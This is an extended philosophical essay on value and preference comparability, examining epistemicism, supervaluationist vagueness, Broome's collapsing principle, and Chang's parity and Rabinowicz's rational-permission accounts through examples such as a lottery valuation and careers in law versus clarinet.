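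The principle behind this argument has critics. Johan Gustafsson has defended a theory of the value of lives in which some lives are "blank" (neither good, bad, nor neutral) and a good life need not be better than a blank one. Flanigan and Halstead reply that this theory is highly controversial and that their principle could still hold for things other than lives.

Defenders of the ignorance reading can also reply to critics who find exact boundaries incredible that existing versions of the rival theories imply them too. On those theories, two careers can be incomparable or on a par, but enough extra salary will eventually make one of them better, and there is an exact dollar amount at which that happens.

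### Arguments that everything is comparable

Some philosophers defend comparability without relying on epistemicism. Donald Regan (1997) argued from the needs of practical reason, though Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl report in *The case for comparability* (2022) that he defended comparability only for "good" in G. E. Moore's sense. Roughly, he argued that someone who chooses one option over another for a reason must be able to see it as at least as good as the other. But people often just pick, as the shopper does with the tins, and this is easy to understand. Even if good reasoning did need a complete ranking of values, it would not follow that each person has one of their own.

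Dorr and colleagues start their own argument from language, defending a principle about every comparative, including "better", "funnier" and "likes more". They hold that one of any two things is at least as funny, good or blue as the other, unless the word doesn't apply to one of them at all (the number five isn't blue to any degree). Much of their evidence comes from inferences that people make without hesitation, such as that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. This inference could fail if the two papers could be incomparable, because Taylor's might then not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better.

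They also rely on Strong Monotonicity, a stronger version of the principle about Elton and Freddie. It implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose there is a long series of possible careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 a year more than the last. The first isn't good and the last is, so somewhere in the series a career that isn't good comes just before one that is. According to believers in incomparability, some career in law is incomparable with both. But if the law career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it can't be incomparable with both.

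A defender of incomparability could reply that there is no such law career at the point where careers become good. But Dorr and colleagues argue that the same problem arises where careers become very good, extremely good or among the best. The defender would have to make an exception at each of these points, although $10 seems to matter no more there than anywhere else. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) rejects the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that things can be incomparable in value.

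Dorr and colleagues' principle applies to comparatives, and "prefers" is not one, so they propose that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if the person likes it more. It would be very odd to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. Finnish speakers naturally express a preference for tea over coffee by saying that they like tea more, and Irish speakers by saying that tea is "better with" them. The lottery respondent likes the lottery and each sum of money to some degree. So for every sum from £17 to £35, they like the lottery more, like the money more, or like them equally. Because they like more money better than less, there must be a highest sum that they don't prefer to the lottery. If that sum is £24.37, they prefer £24.38 to the lottery.

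The same reasoning has other consequences that many people will find hard to accept. One is that nobody, however irrational, has cyclical preferences, because if you like A more than B and B more than C, you like A more than C. Most decision theorists think it obvious that people can have them. Another is that everyone has an exact numerical degree of belief in every proposition in which they have any confidence. Dorr and colleagues accept both consequences but recognise that some readers will take them as further reasons to reject the principle.

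The inferences are good evidence about how people use comparatives, but much less clearly evidence about 1,800 separate comparisons in one person's mind, one for each penny between £17 and £35. People may have developed the habit of inferring "better" from "not as bad" or "not as good" because it works for nearly all the comparisons they bother to make. Dorr and colleagues reply that many generalisations hold in most cases without ever seeming to be valid inferences, so their opponents need to explain why these inferences seem valid.

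A deeper problem for the ignorance reading is that Dorr and colleagues explain hard cases as cases of vagueness. They think that when people deny that either of two comedians is funnier, and also deny that they are equally funny, they mean only that none of these is *definitely* so. Opponents object that nothing favours one particular way of weighing the things that make someone funny. Dorr and colleagues answer that a single correct weighting is no more incredible than a single cent that makes a career good, and that using vague words already commits us to sharp cutoffs like that. But a category with vague edges can still have clear cases, so some pairs of careers may be clearly incomparable even if there is no exact point at which two careers become incomparable.

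Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, the respondent might not have a definite hidden value. Their principle requires that some sum be the highest one the respondent doesn't prefer to the lottery, but it doesn't require that any particular sum definitely be that one. They mention several theories of vagueness compatible with their logic, only some of which are epistemicist. Getting from complete preferences to a definite £24.37 that the respondent merely doesn't know still requires epistemicism or some fact about the respondent that settles the figure.

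### What could make it £24.37 rather than £24.38?

The respondent's behaviour is an obvious place to look for such a fact. Dorr and colleagues doubt that "prefers" is tied closely enough to behaviour to be defined by it, but they suggest that anyone who wants a behavioural definition should say that a person prefers the option they are *more* disposed to choose. Someone can be more disposed to choose one option even if they have no stable disposition to choose either. On this definition, the value of the lottery is the sum at which the respondent is equally disposed to take the money or the lottery, which could well be £24.37.

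This definition gives an exact answer, but perhaps too easily. A shopper who takes the right-hand of two identical tins six times out of ten is more disposed to take that tin, but does not prefer it. We could correct for this by swapping the tins and averaging. The lottery needs similar corrections, but it is much less clear what they should be. Suppose the respondent's balance point is £24.37 when the table starts at £17 and works up, but £25.10 when it starts at £35 and works down. It may also be lower when they are tired and higher when they have just been paid. The true value would be some average over all these circumstances, and weighting them slightly differently would change it by some number of pence. Nothing about the respondent seems to determine how much each circumstance should count.

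Judgments are even less promising. Several philosophers hold that to prefer something is to judge it better. On that view, the respondent has no preference in the doubtful rows, because they have made no judgment there. Dorr and colleagues reject the view, partly because "I prefer vanilla, although I'm not sure it's better" makes sense. They add that someone who thinks an option may be much better, and is sure it is at worst slightly worse, can prefer it without judging that it *is* better. The person choosing between the flats was in that position. But these arguments leave open what preferences are. A believer in hidden values might appeal to the judgment the respondent would reach if they reasoned perfectly, but perfect reasoning might lead to more than one answer.

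The remaining candidate is something in the brain or mind that measures every option on one scale, a common currency of value. If the brain assigned one quantity to the lottery and another to each sum of money, the respondent would prefer whichever option had the larger quantity. The respondent could easily have this exact preference without knowing it, as the ignorance reading claims, because people can't observe their own brain activity.

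The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argue that people have no universal scale of this kind. They think people can compare options only in terms of a "covering value", which depends on their goals, motives and current state. Someone might compare two jobs by pay on one day and by time with their family on another, with no further scale for weighing pay against family time. Walasek and Brown think models in which people rank options or follow simple rules should replace models in which people maximise a single quantity. If they are right, the lottery respondent might rank the lottery above £25 when thinking about the chance of £35 and below it when thinking about the risk of £17, and have no overall ranking.

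Defenders of a common currency can argue that people eventually choose between very different things, so something must bring the competing considerations together. But this shows only that people can settle a choice when they have to, as a shopper can with two identical tins. Brain imaging and recordings of neurons provide better evidence. In parts of the frontal lobe, neuroscientists have found activity that rises with the value of goods as different as food and money. But a signal that appears while someone is choosing may be part of how they form a preference at that moment, and it need not have had the same strength beforehand. Even a lasting signal would vary from second to second. To get £24.37 from it, one would have to average it over some period, and as with the balance points, a different period would give a different number of pence.

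An epistemicist can accept all of this and say that the way people use the word "prefer" settles which circumstances count and over what period to average, although nobody can work out how. But then the exact figure depends partly on how other people use the word. If English speakers had used "prefer" very slightly differently, the respondent's hidden value might have been £24.38, although nothing in the respondent would have been different. The exact penny would therefore be a poor guide to what the respondent wants. Dorr and colleagues make a related point about degrees of belief. They say that, on the popular view that vagueness comes from language, whether a word is vague as applied to someone depends heavily on things outside that person.

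If epistemicism is true, the exact boundary would also be impossible to find. A value learner could supply every missing fact about the lottery, record millions of choices, measure the respondent's brain activity and correct for every bias it found. None of this evidence would show whether "prefers the money" becomes true at £24.37 or at £24.38. A learner that reported £24.37 might be right, but only by luck.

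## Vagueness without a hidden answer

If no evidence could show whether "prefers the money" becomes true at £24.37 or at £24.38, there may be no fact to discover. The way people use "bald" settles that a man with ten hairs is bald and that a man with a full head of hair is not, but many philosophers think it doesn't settle whether some men in between are bald. On this view, "prefers" works the same way. The respondent prefers the lottery to £20 and £30 to the lottery, but nothing about them or about English settles how they rank the lottery against £25.

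Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, argues that comparatives behave like other vague words. If a very bad novelist, Thomas Talentless, became more insightful in tiny steps until he was clearly better than David Lodge, no single step would seem enough to put him ahead, just as no single hair seems to make the difference between being bald and not. Likewise, if a sum of money rises from £17 to £35 a penny at a time, the respondent clearly prefers the money to the lottery by the end, yet no single penny seems to bring about the change.

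### True on every sharpening

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine set out in 1975, explains how to reason with such words. It starts from sharpenings, the admissible ways of making a vague word exact. A claim is true if it holds on every sharpening and false if it fails on every sharpening. If it holds on some and fails on others, it is neither true nor false.

The lottery pays £27.80 on average, and someone who dislikes risk will value it at less than that. Suppose nothing settles whether the respondent's deduction for risk is £3.80, £2.80 or £1.80. This gives three sharpenings, on which the lottery is worth exactly £24, £25 or £26 to them. A realistic list would be much longer. A value of £20 is not admissible, because the respondent clearly prefers the lottery to £20.

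| Claim about the respondent | Lottery worth £24 | Lottery worth £25 | Lottery worth £26 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers £30 to the lottery | Holds | Holds | Holds | True |
| Prefers £25.50 to £25 | Holds | Holds | Holds | True |
| Prefers £25 to the lottery | Holds | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Is exactly indifferent between £25 and the lottery | Fails | Holds | Fails | Neither |
| Prefers the lottery to £25 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Neither |
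| Prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent | Holds | Holds | Holds | True |

None of the three claims about £25 and the lottery is true, because each is false on at least one sharpening. But every sharpening makes one of them true, so it is true that the respondent either prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, points out that supervaluationists treat "he is bald or he is not bald" in the same way. Wherever we draw the line, a man with thinning hair is on one side of it or the other, even if no fact settles which.

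Supervaluationists hold that this "either-or" claim is true because of how the three relations fit together, even if nothing makes any one of its parts true. The claim would be true of any sum of money, so we learn nothing from it about the respondent's attitude to £25.

The claim that the lottery is worth *some* exact sum to the respondent also holds on every sharpening, although it isn't true of any particular sum. With these sharpenings, the respondent's preferences are complete, but they have no hidden value. Someone who believes in a hidden value could treat the same three sums as hypotheses, one of which is right, give each a probability, and look for evidence to rule some out. This would make no sense for sharpenings, because none of them is the right one.

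### A line of options and a fixed standard

Broome asked whether vagueness accounts for all such cases, or whether some comparisons fail outright. He used what he called a standard configuration, which consists of a line of options ranked in some respect and one fixed option outside the line, the standard. Options at the top of the line beat the standard, and the standard beats options at the bottom. For example, we could rank churches by how impressive they are, from St Peter's down to a small chapel, and compare each with Stonehenge. The lottery table is also a standard configuration, with the sums of money as the line and the lottery as the standard. Piggins and Salles (2007) apply the device to one person's preferences as well as to judgments about what is better for society.

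There may be a zone between the top and the bottom where the comparison has no clear answer. Broome distinguishes two forms this could take. In *hard* indeterminacy, it is false that either option beats the other and false that they are equal. For the respondent, this would be a preference gap. In *soft* indeterminacy, these claims are neither true nor false, and the whole zone is vague.

A natural compromise is a gap with blurred edges. Suppose the respondent definitely has a gap from £24.50 to £25.50, and it is vague whether the gap extends as far as £26. Broome argues that this is impossible because of the *collapsing principle*: if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. Here F can be any word that comes in degrees. To apply the principle to preferences, assume, with Dorr and colleagues, that people prefer whatever they like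 more:

1. The respondent does not like the lottery more than £25.50, which is inside the gap, so it is false that they like it more than £26.
2. Since £26 is on the blurred edge, it is not false that they like £26 more than the lottery.
3. By the collapsing principle, they like £26 more than the lottery.
4. So £26 is not on the blurred edge after all.

The same reasoning applies to every other sum on either edge. If there is a gap, its edges must be sharp, and a single penny must take the respondent from definitely having no preference to definitely preferring the money. Broome finds such sharp edges implausible. He concludes that vagueness rules out incomparability, so there is no gap and the whole zone is vague.

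Broome defends the collapsing principle with an example in which Canberra names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose it is plainly false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Broome thinks that Exe should obviously get the suburb, and that this could not be obvious unless Exe were greater. But it could also be obvious because Exe is the safe choice. Exe is certainly not the lesser of the two and might count as the greater, which is a good reason to give Exe the suburb even if it is not true that Exe is greater.

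### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (Carlson 2004) compares two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally good in every respect that clearly matters. Alf has more rhetorical skill, and nothing settles whether this skill makes someone a better philosopher. It certainly doesn't make anyone worse, so it is false that Beth is better. It is neither true nor false that Alf is better, yet the collapsing principle implies that he is.

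Broome replied in 2009 that the principle itself rules out this kind of indefiniteness, which won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle. Constantinescu offers a better defence by separating vagueness about which qualities count, as with Alf's rhetorical skill, from vagueness about how much weight each one gets. Constantinescu restricts the principle to words whose relevant qualities are settled. The restricted principle would still cover the lottery, since only the prizes and their chances matter and the respondent's difficulty is in weighing them.

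The restriction does not help with the examples in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014). Elson imagines preferring to holiday in large countries, without caring how large they are. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Otherwise the three are equally good destinations. It is false that Ireland is better than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland, so by the collapsing principle France is better. France could be better than Ireland only if it were large, so France is large. But the same reasoning shows that China is better than France, so France is not large.

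In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), Gustafsson objects that a borderline-large country might be better than one that isn't large, in which case there is no contradiction. Broome nevertheless accepts Elson's example in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, eds., 2022). On any sharpening where France is not large, it is exactly as good as Ireland. So France can be definitely better than Ireland only if it is large on every sharpening, which would mean it isn't a borderline case.

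Gustafsson also rejects the principle, but for a simpler reason. If two would-be cavaliers differ only in that one has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald, and baldness makes someone a worse cavalier, then the borderline bald man is certainly not better. But whether the man with a full head of hair is better should be as unsettled as whether the other man is bald.

In all these examples, one option wins on some sharpenings and ties on the rest. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, therefore propose a weaker version, whose conclusion is only that x is definitely either more F than y *or equally F*. This version allows Alf to be either better than Beth or exactly as good, but it still rules out a gap with blurred edges, because a blurred edge could contain at most one sum. Suppose £25.80 and £26 are both on the upper edge. The weaker principle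 implies that the respondent definitely likes £25.80 at least as much as the lottery. They like £26 more than £25.80, so they definitely like £26 more than the lottery, and £26 is not on the edge.

Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle, and someone who believes in gaps has a reason to reject it. They can hold that the respondent prefers £26 on some sharpenings, while on others £26 falls inside the gap, which is not a tie. Supervaluationism allows this because a sharpening could itself contain a gap with exact edges. If the gap runs from £24 to £26 on one sharpening and from £24.50 to £25.50 on another, then on both the respondent has no preference at £25 and is not indifferent. Rabinowicz has shown how to add vagueness to a formal model that also allows incommensurable options.

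In *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), Andersson defended the original principle against most objections but concluded that, without a better argument for the principle, the debate seemed to have reached a stalemate. Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) have since raised a new objection based on stranger comparisons.

### Sartre's student

Broome's 2022 chapter relies less on the principle, which he now thinks may hold only in common cases. Its main argument for vagueness is about choice and adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. Broome supposes that on the first day the student could travel fairly safely but chooses to stay. By the next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, though he could have made the safer journey the day before.

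If staying is incomparable with both journeys, neither choice was wrong, since he never chose something worse than the alternative. If the comparison is vague, one of his choices was wrong, although there may be no fact about which. This is because, on every sharpening, either the safer journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one.

The same reasoning applies to the respondent who turned down £25 for the lottery on Monday but accepted £24.50 on Tuesday. Monday's choice was a mistake if the lottery is worth £24, and Tuesday's was a mistake if it is worth £25 or £26. Levi would allow both choices, but on Broome's view at least one of them went against the respondent's preferences. The same would be true if the lottery had a fixed hidden value for the respondent.

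This argument will convince only those who already think the student must have gone wrong. Broome himself once held that the student had not gone wrong, and that people's tendency to stick to their intentions would normally protect him from the bad outcome. The student could also have changed his mind overnight for good reasons.

### The argument from simplicity

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017) defends Broome's conclusion without the collapsing principle. Elson argues that words like "better" are vague anyway, and that if their vagueness explains hard comparisons, we have no reason to add a further relation such as parity. Andersson (2017) also argues that vagueness is a reason to doubt claims of parity and incomparability.

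To show that evaluative words are vague, Elson imagines three people who each give £5 a month to charity. This is stingy for a king but not for a pauper. Whether the gift is stingy depends on how rich the giver is, so a merchant who is borderline rich must be borderline stingy.

Elson then explains hard comparisons by vague "exchange rates" between different merits. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between a cheap beach holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba. Suppose a holiday's total score is

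*S* = α*P* + *A*,

where *P* is its score for price, *A* its score for adventure, and α the weight that price gets. Suppose also that nothing settles whether α is 0.5 or 0.6. If Florida scores 20 for price and 1 for adventure, its total is 11 or 13. If Churchill scores 0 and 12, its total is 12 either way, so which holiday is better depends on the unsettled weight. But if Churchill scored 14 for adventure, it would win on both weights.

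This explains why comparisons between options with different merits tend to be hard but are not always. It also explains why two very different options are hardly ever exactly equal. Florida and Churchill would be definitely equal only if their totals matched on every admissible weight.

Elson does not claim to have proved that incomparability never occurs. An opponent could still find hard cases that vagueness cannot explain. Chang argues that most hard cases are like this, because an arbitrary decision settles a borderline case but not a hard one.

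Elson's argument is also weaker for preferences than for betterness. Parity would add a fourth relation to the three familiar ones, but a preference gap is only the absence of an attitude. A theory of preference needs gaps anyway, to describe people who have never considered the options. Explaining the respondent's uncertainty by vagueness would then be no simpler than explaining it by a gap.

### The ends of the range are blurred too

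The three sharpenings at £24, £25 and £26 still produce exact cutoffs. On one of them the respondent is exactly indifferent at £26, so it is not true that they prefer £26 to the lottery. But they prefer £26.01 on all three, so at that amount the claim is true. The theory was meant to avoid an exact penny at which "prefers the money" changes from false to true, yet it implies that the claim stops being false at £24.01 and becomes true at £26.01.

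Broome admits that even soft indeterminacy has a sharp boundary between the cases where a comparison is true and those where it is not. He calls this paradoxical but thinks it less bad than a sharp boundary between "false" and "true", since the change from "neither true nor false" to "true" is less abrupt. He also suggests that a claim can become more true as it holds on more sharpenings. "Prefers the money" holds on one of the three sharpenings at £24.50, on two at £25.50 and on all three at £26.50. This makes the transition more gradual, but the last step still happens at an exact penny.

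A common response is that "admissible sharpening" is vague too. Suppose that on one reasonable way of deciding what is admissible, the lottery's possible values run from £23.50 to £26.50, and on another they run from £23.20 to £26.80. The claim that the respondent prefers £26.70 to the lottery is true on the first and neither true nor false on the second, so £26.70 is a borderline case of a borderline case. This is called higher-order vagueness, and it continues at further levels because the choice between £26.50 and £26.80 as the upper limit has no exact answer either.

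The ends of an imprecision interval therefore need the same caution as a single value. The respondent may have been no more certain where to start and stop ticking "not sure" than where to switch from the lottery to the money. If so, a researcher who replaces £25 with "£23.50 to £26.50" is reporting two falsely precise figures instead of one. It would be safer to report that the respondent clearly prefers the lottery to £22, clearly prefers £28 to the lottery, and has no clear preference somewhere in between.

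### Relying on some comparisons and choosing the rest

A comparison that holds on every sharpening is true, so we can rely on it even if the person has no exact values. Suppose a second lottery uses the same numbered balls but has a top prize of £36 instead of £35. It never pays less than the first and pays £1 more 60% of the time, so the respondent prefers it on every sharpening. With the same three deductions for risk, it is worth £24.60, £25.60 or £26.60, so its range overlaps most of the first lottery's range. We can see that the comparison is settled only by comparing the lotteries one sharpening at a time, so someone who had only the two ranges might conclude that it was unsettled.

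Where the sharpenings disagree, choosing one reveals nothing more about the person. An economist who records the lottery's value as £25 because it is the midpoint is adopting a convention, which may be useful if a form needs a single number, but £24 or £26 would fit the respondent's preferences equally well. If the respondent settled on £25 themselves, they too would be creating a value rather than discovering one.

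## Parity, rough equality and incomparability

On the simplest version of the vagueness view, every sharpening ranks the two options exactly, but nothing makes one sharpening the right one. Three other views deny that there is an exact ranking. Suppose someone knew every fact about Raz's two careers, as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and used words with perfect precision. On these views, they would still conclude that neither career is better and that the two are not exactly equal. The views differ about how the careers do compare. If they are incomparable, no other comparison holds between them. If they are roughly equal, they are equally good, but only imprecisely. If they are on a par, a fourth relation holds between them, alongside better, worse and equal.

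### Incomparability

Chang calls two things incomparable if only negative relations hold between them. Positive relations, such as "better than" or "a whole lot worse than", describe how two things are related, while negative ones, such as "not worse than", describe only how they are not related. Incomparability is different from a comparison that makes no sense, such as ranking the number five against a Mozart concerto for beauty of sound, since numbers make no sound. It does make sense to ask whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, because both were creative, and the only doubt is whether any positive relation holds between them.

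A difference in kind is not enough by itself to make two artists incomparable. For example, a hopeless sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart, even though sculpture and music are very different arts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises another of Raz's arguments. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz attributed this partly to what accepting would symbolise, because he thought that having such a relationship involves judging companionship and money incomparable. He rejected the view that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who chose the money was acting against reason. Someone willing to make the trade may have a fulfilling life, but on Raz's view they are not capable of that kind of companionship.

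Chang objected that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also shows at most that spouses have to *believe* companionship and money are incomparable, and that belief could be false even if their relationship depends on it. Still, Raz's example shows a distinct reason for refusing to name a price. A person who won't put a figure on a month with their spouse may be quite sure of their refusal, whereas the lottery respondent tries to find a figure and can't.

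### Rough equality

James Griffin and Derek Parfit thought that equality can be inexact. In their sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are roughly equal if neither is worse than the other, and something better than one of them need not be better than the other. Unlike exact equality, rough equality can still hold after one of the things is slightly improved. Parfit's novelist, for example, can be roughly equal to a poet and also to a slightly better poet. In ordinary speech, "roughly equal" means instead that the difference between two things is small or that it hardly matters which we choose.

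Two incomparable things would also pass this test. Unlike them, roughly equal things can be compared, so it is true, and worth knowing, that the poet and the novelist are about equally good.

Parfit first described rough equality in 1984. In 2016 he called the phenomenon "evaluative imprecision" and denied that it comes from vague concepts or ignorance, or that it is a kind of vagueness in the world itself. He wrote that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". On Chang's reading of his earlier work, Parfit kept the three familiar relations but allowed each to be either precise or rough, so that one poet could be roughly better than another. Parity, by contrast, is meant to be an additional relation. But Parfit said so little about what imprecision is that the two ideas are hard to tell apart, and Rabinowicz defines imprecise equality in the same way as parity.

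If preferences can be imprecise in Parfit's sense, the respondent might value the lottery at roughly £25. "Roughly" would then describe the value itself, not the respondent's knowledge of it, so no amount of introspection would reveal an exact figure.

### A difference that favours neither side

Chang thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" have overlooked a fourth relation, parity. In her view, they make the same mistake as someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and so has to call two equally good things incomparable.

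To explain what they have overlooked, Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, starts from the idea of a difference in value. Such a difference may or may not favour one side, and its size may or may not be zero:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is it larger than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
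| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

Between incomparable things there is no overall difference in value, not even a difference of zero. But a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie might be on a par, delicious in such different ways that they differ in tastiness without either being tastier. Nothing is on a par with itself, and two things can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. For example, the pie with whipped cream and the pie without it may both be on a par with the sorbet, although the pie is tastier with cream.

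A difference with a size but no direction sounds odd if we picture value as a line, where one of any two separate points must be higher. It is ordinary on a map, since two towns can be ten miles apart without either being further north. The analogy is limited, though. Everyone agrees that the desserts differ in several respects, but parity also requires a difference in *overall* tastiness when all those respects are taken together, and a believer in incomparability can deny this.

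Chang suggests that two things are on a par if they are very different in kind but in the same "neighbourhood" of value, like two very different essays that both get a B. She admits that one B essay might still be better than another, and says that the neighbourhoods would then have to be smaller. This makes neighbourhoods hard to use as a test, because to know whether one is small enough, we would already have to know that neither essay in it is better.

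### From a hopeless sculptor to Michelangelo

Chang's main argument that some of these pairs are comparable is the chaining argument. It assumes that the small improvement argument has already shown that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. It then goes as follows:

1. Make Michelangelo slightly worse in one respect at a time, until the line of imaginary sculptors ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad.
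2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. When two things are very different in kind, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and with the one after that, all the way to Michelangelo.
5. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold.

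The third step is the key principle. Chang finds it hard to believe that a tiny change could make such different things incomparable, but she accepts that the principle does not hold everywhere. Suppose we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's, and we count one situation as better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If you and I have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and of 9 and 10 in another, the two situations are incomparable. But raising your 9 to 10 makes the second situation better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable situations comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can weigh the relevant merits against each other and no rule of this kind applies.

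Chang also considers small changes that introduce a new consideration. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer may join the upper class, which could matter in its own right. The steps would then differ in more than one respect. Chang thinks the line of sculptors avoids this problem, and she needs only one example that works.

Her first restriction causes more trouble. Someone may think that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable precisely because musical and sculptural merits can't be fully weighed against each other. By applying the principle to the two artists, Chang assumes that their merits can be weighed in this way.

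### One small step at a time

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the chaining argument to a sorites, a puzzle like the one about baldness, in which small steps lead to an absurd conclusion. Chang had already answered this comparison by noting that a good argument can have the same form. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so every number reached this way is natural. A sorites fails because it contains a vague word, and Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case.

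Elson accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that the vagueness could be elsewhere. Michelangelo might be *definitely* incomparable with Mozart, in the middle of a zone of incomparability with blurred edges. No single improvement would then seem to take a sculptor into the zone, just as no single pound seems to make anyone rich. The third step would seem true even though it was false. If the zone has sharp edges instead, one small improvement does take a sculptor into it, and the third step is just the claim that this doesn't happen. Either way, the argument gives believers in incomparability no new reason to change their minds. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity doesn't exist.

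Chang answers that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless "better", "worse" or "equally good" were vague as well. But Elson can accept this. In borderline cases, it is unsettled whether a sculptor is worse than Mozart or incomparable with him, so "worse" is vague too. A defender of parity might do better to use Broome's argument that a gap cannot have vague boundaries. This would have a serious drawback, because the same argument would give the zone of parity sharp boundaries.

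Henrik Andersson objects that the third step begs the question. If every difference consists of many small differences in single respects, the principle rules out nearly all incomparability from the start. Chang replies that she applies the principle only to some cases and that readers should think about those cases for themselves. In 2009 Martijn Boot rejected the principle and argued that the small improvement argument supports Raz's view instead. The chaining argument is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already feel that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

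### Deciding by the toss of a coin

Even if that feeling is right, the artists might still be comparable, because one of the familiar relations might hold while it is vague which. Chang's main argument against this starts with a sorting task. Jack has to put Herbert, whose hair is thinning, into one of two piles, "bald" or "not bald". Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair, and nothing practical depends on the answer, so he may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, because there was nothing more to get right.

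Suppose Jack has to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. If he tosses a coin, he hasn't answered the question. If Jill gives the opposite answer, they disagree about something, and each can offer arguments. Chang says that hard cases leave a "resolutional remainder", meaning that stipulating an answer doesn't settle how the two things compare. She concludes that hard cases are not borderline cases.

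Several philosophers have tried to explain the remainder while still treating these cases as vague. Constantinescu and J. Robert Williams suggest that a coin toss seems wrong because so much depends on choices like the one between two careers. Chang replies that a coin toss also seems wrong when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings, where very little is at stake. She adds that the remainder is not a feeling of unease, since a teacher who tossed a coin confidently would still not have settled which painting was more beautiful.

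Another reply is that tossing a coin amounts to choosing a sharpening, which is one admissible way of weighing the different merits. Chang answers that people also disagree in substance about the weights. Nobody can settle by stipulation whether originality matters more than clarity in a philosopher, because that is a question for argument. She allows that some disputes are about words. If Jack counts fame during an artist's lifetime as part of creativity and Jill doesn't, they could agree to use two different terms.

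This answer is a strong objection to the idea that hard cases are only about how to use a word. But we would also expect an open question with arguments on both sides if one artist were more creative and we didn't know which. Ryan Wasserman objects that the idea of a remainder presupposes this. Chang replies that the open question is which relation holds, and that the answer may be parity. Her reply shows that the remainder is compatible with parity, but the remainder is equally compatible with ignorance.

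The test is no more decisive for preferences. If the lottery respondent tosses a coin and announces that they prefer £25, they may still wonder whether they do. Someone who believes in hidden values would expect this doubt, but a person who has no preference yet and might still form one could also feel it.

Chang's second argument against vagueness concerns changes of mind. Suppose someone turns down a job in banking to become an interior designer, and then gives up design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. If the comparison is vague, at least one of these choices was a mistake, as Broome argued about Sartre's student. Chang thinks neither has to be. In a world where reason settled every choice, people could only discover what they ought to do, never determine it for themselves. That may be grounds for hoping that reason leaves some choices open, but it is weaker evidence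 that it does.

### When rationality permits either preference

Rabinowicz's account of value in terms of rational preferences needs no differences that have a size but no direction. Behind it is Gert's thought that two people with the same information and the same standards could make different and equally rational choices. Rabinowicz makes the account precise with a list of all the preference rankings that rationality permits:

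- X is better than Y if every permitted ranking puts X above Y.
- They are equally good if every permitted ranking puts them level.
- They are on a par if at least one permitted ranking puts X above Y and at least one puts Y above X.
- They are incomparable if every permitted ranking has a gap between them, so that rationality forbids both preference and indifference.

Suppose rationality permits just three rankings of Mozart, Michelangelo and "Mozart+", an imaginary Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple more operas.

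| Position | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Mozart+ | Michelangelo | Mozart+ |
| Middle | Mozart | Mozart+ | Mozart and Michelangelo, level |
| Bottom | Michelangelo | Mozart | |

Mozart+ is above Mozart in all three rankings and is therefore better. But Michelangelo is below both of them in the first ranking and above both in the second, so he is on a par with each. The small improvement argument relies on this pattern, although each of the three rankings is complete.

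The model also allows many more relations than Chang's four. Someone can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent or have a gap, and any combination of one or more of these attitudes may be rationally permissible. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations, four of which count as parity, though Rabinowicz warns that some of the fifteen may never occur. For instance, it is doubtful whether ranking two things of the same kind is ever irrational. The best candidates for such a case are tragic choices like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother has to decide which of her two children will live.

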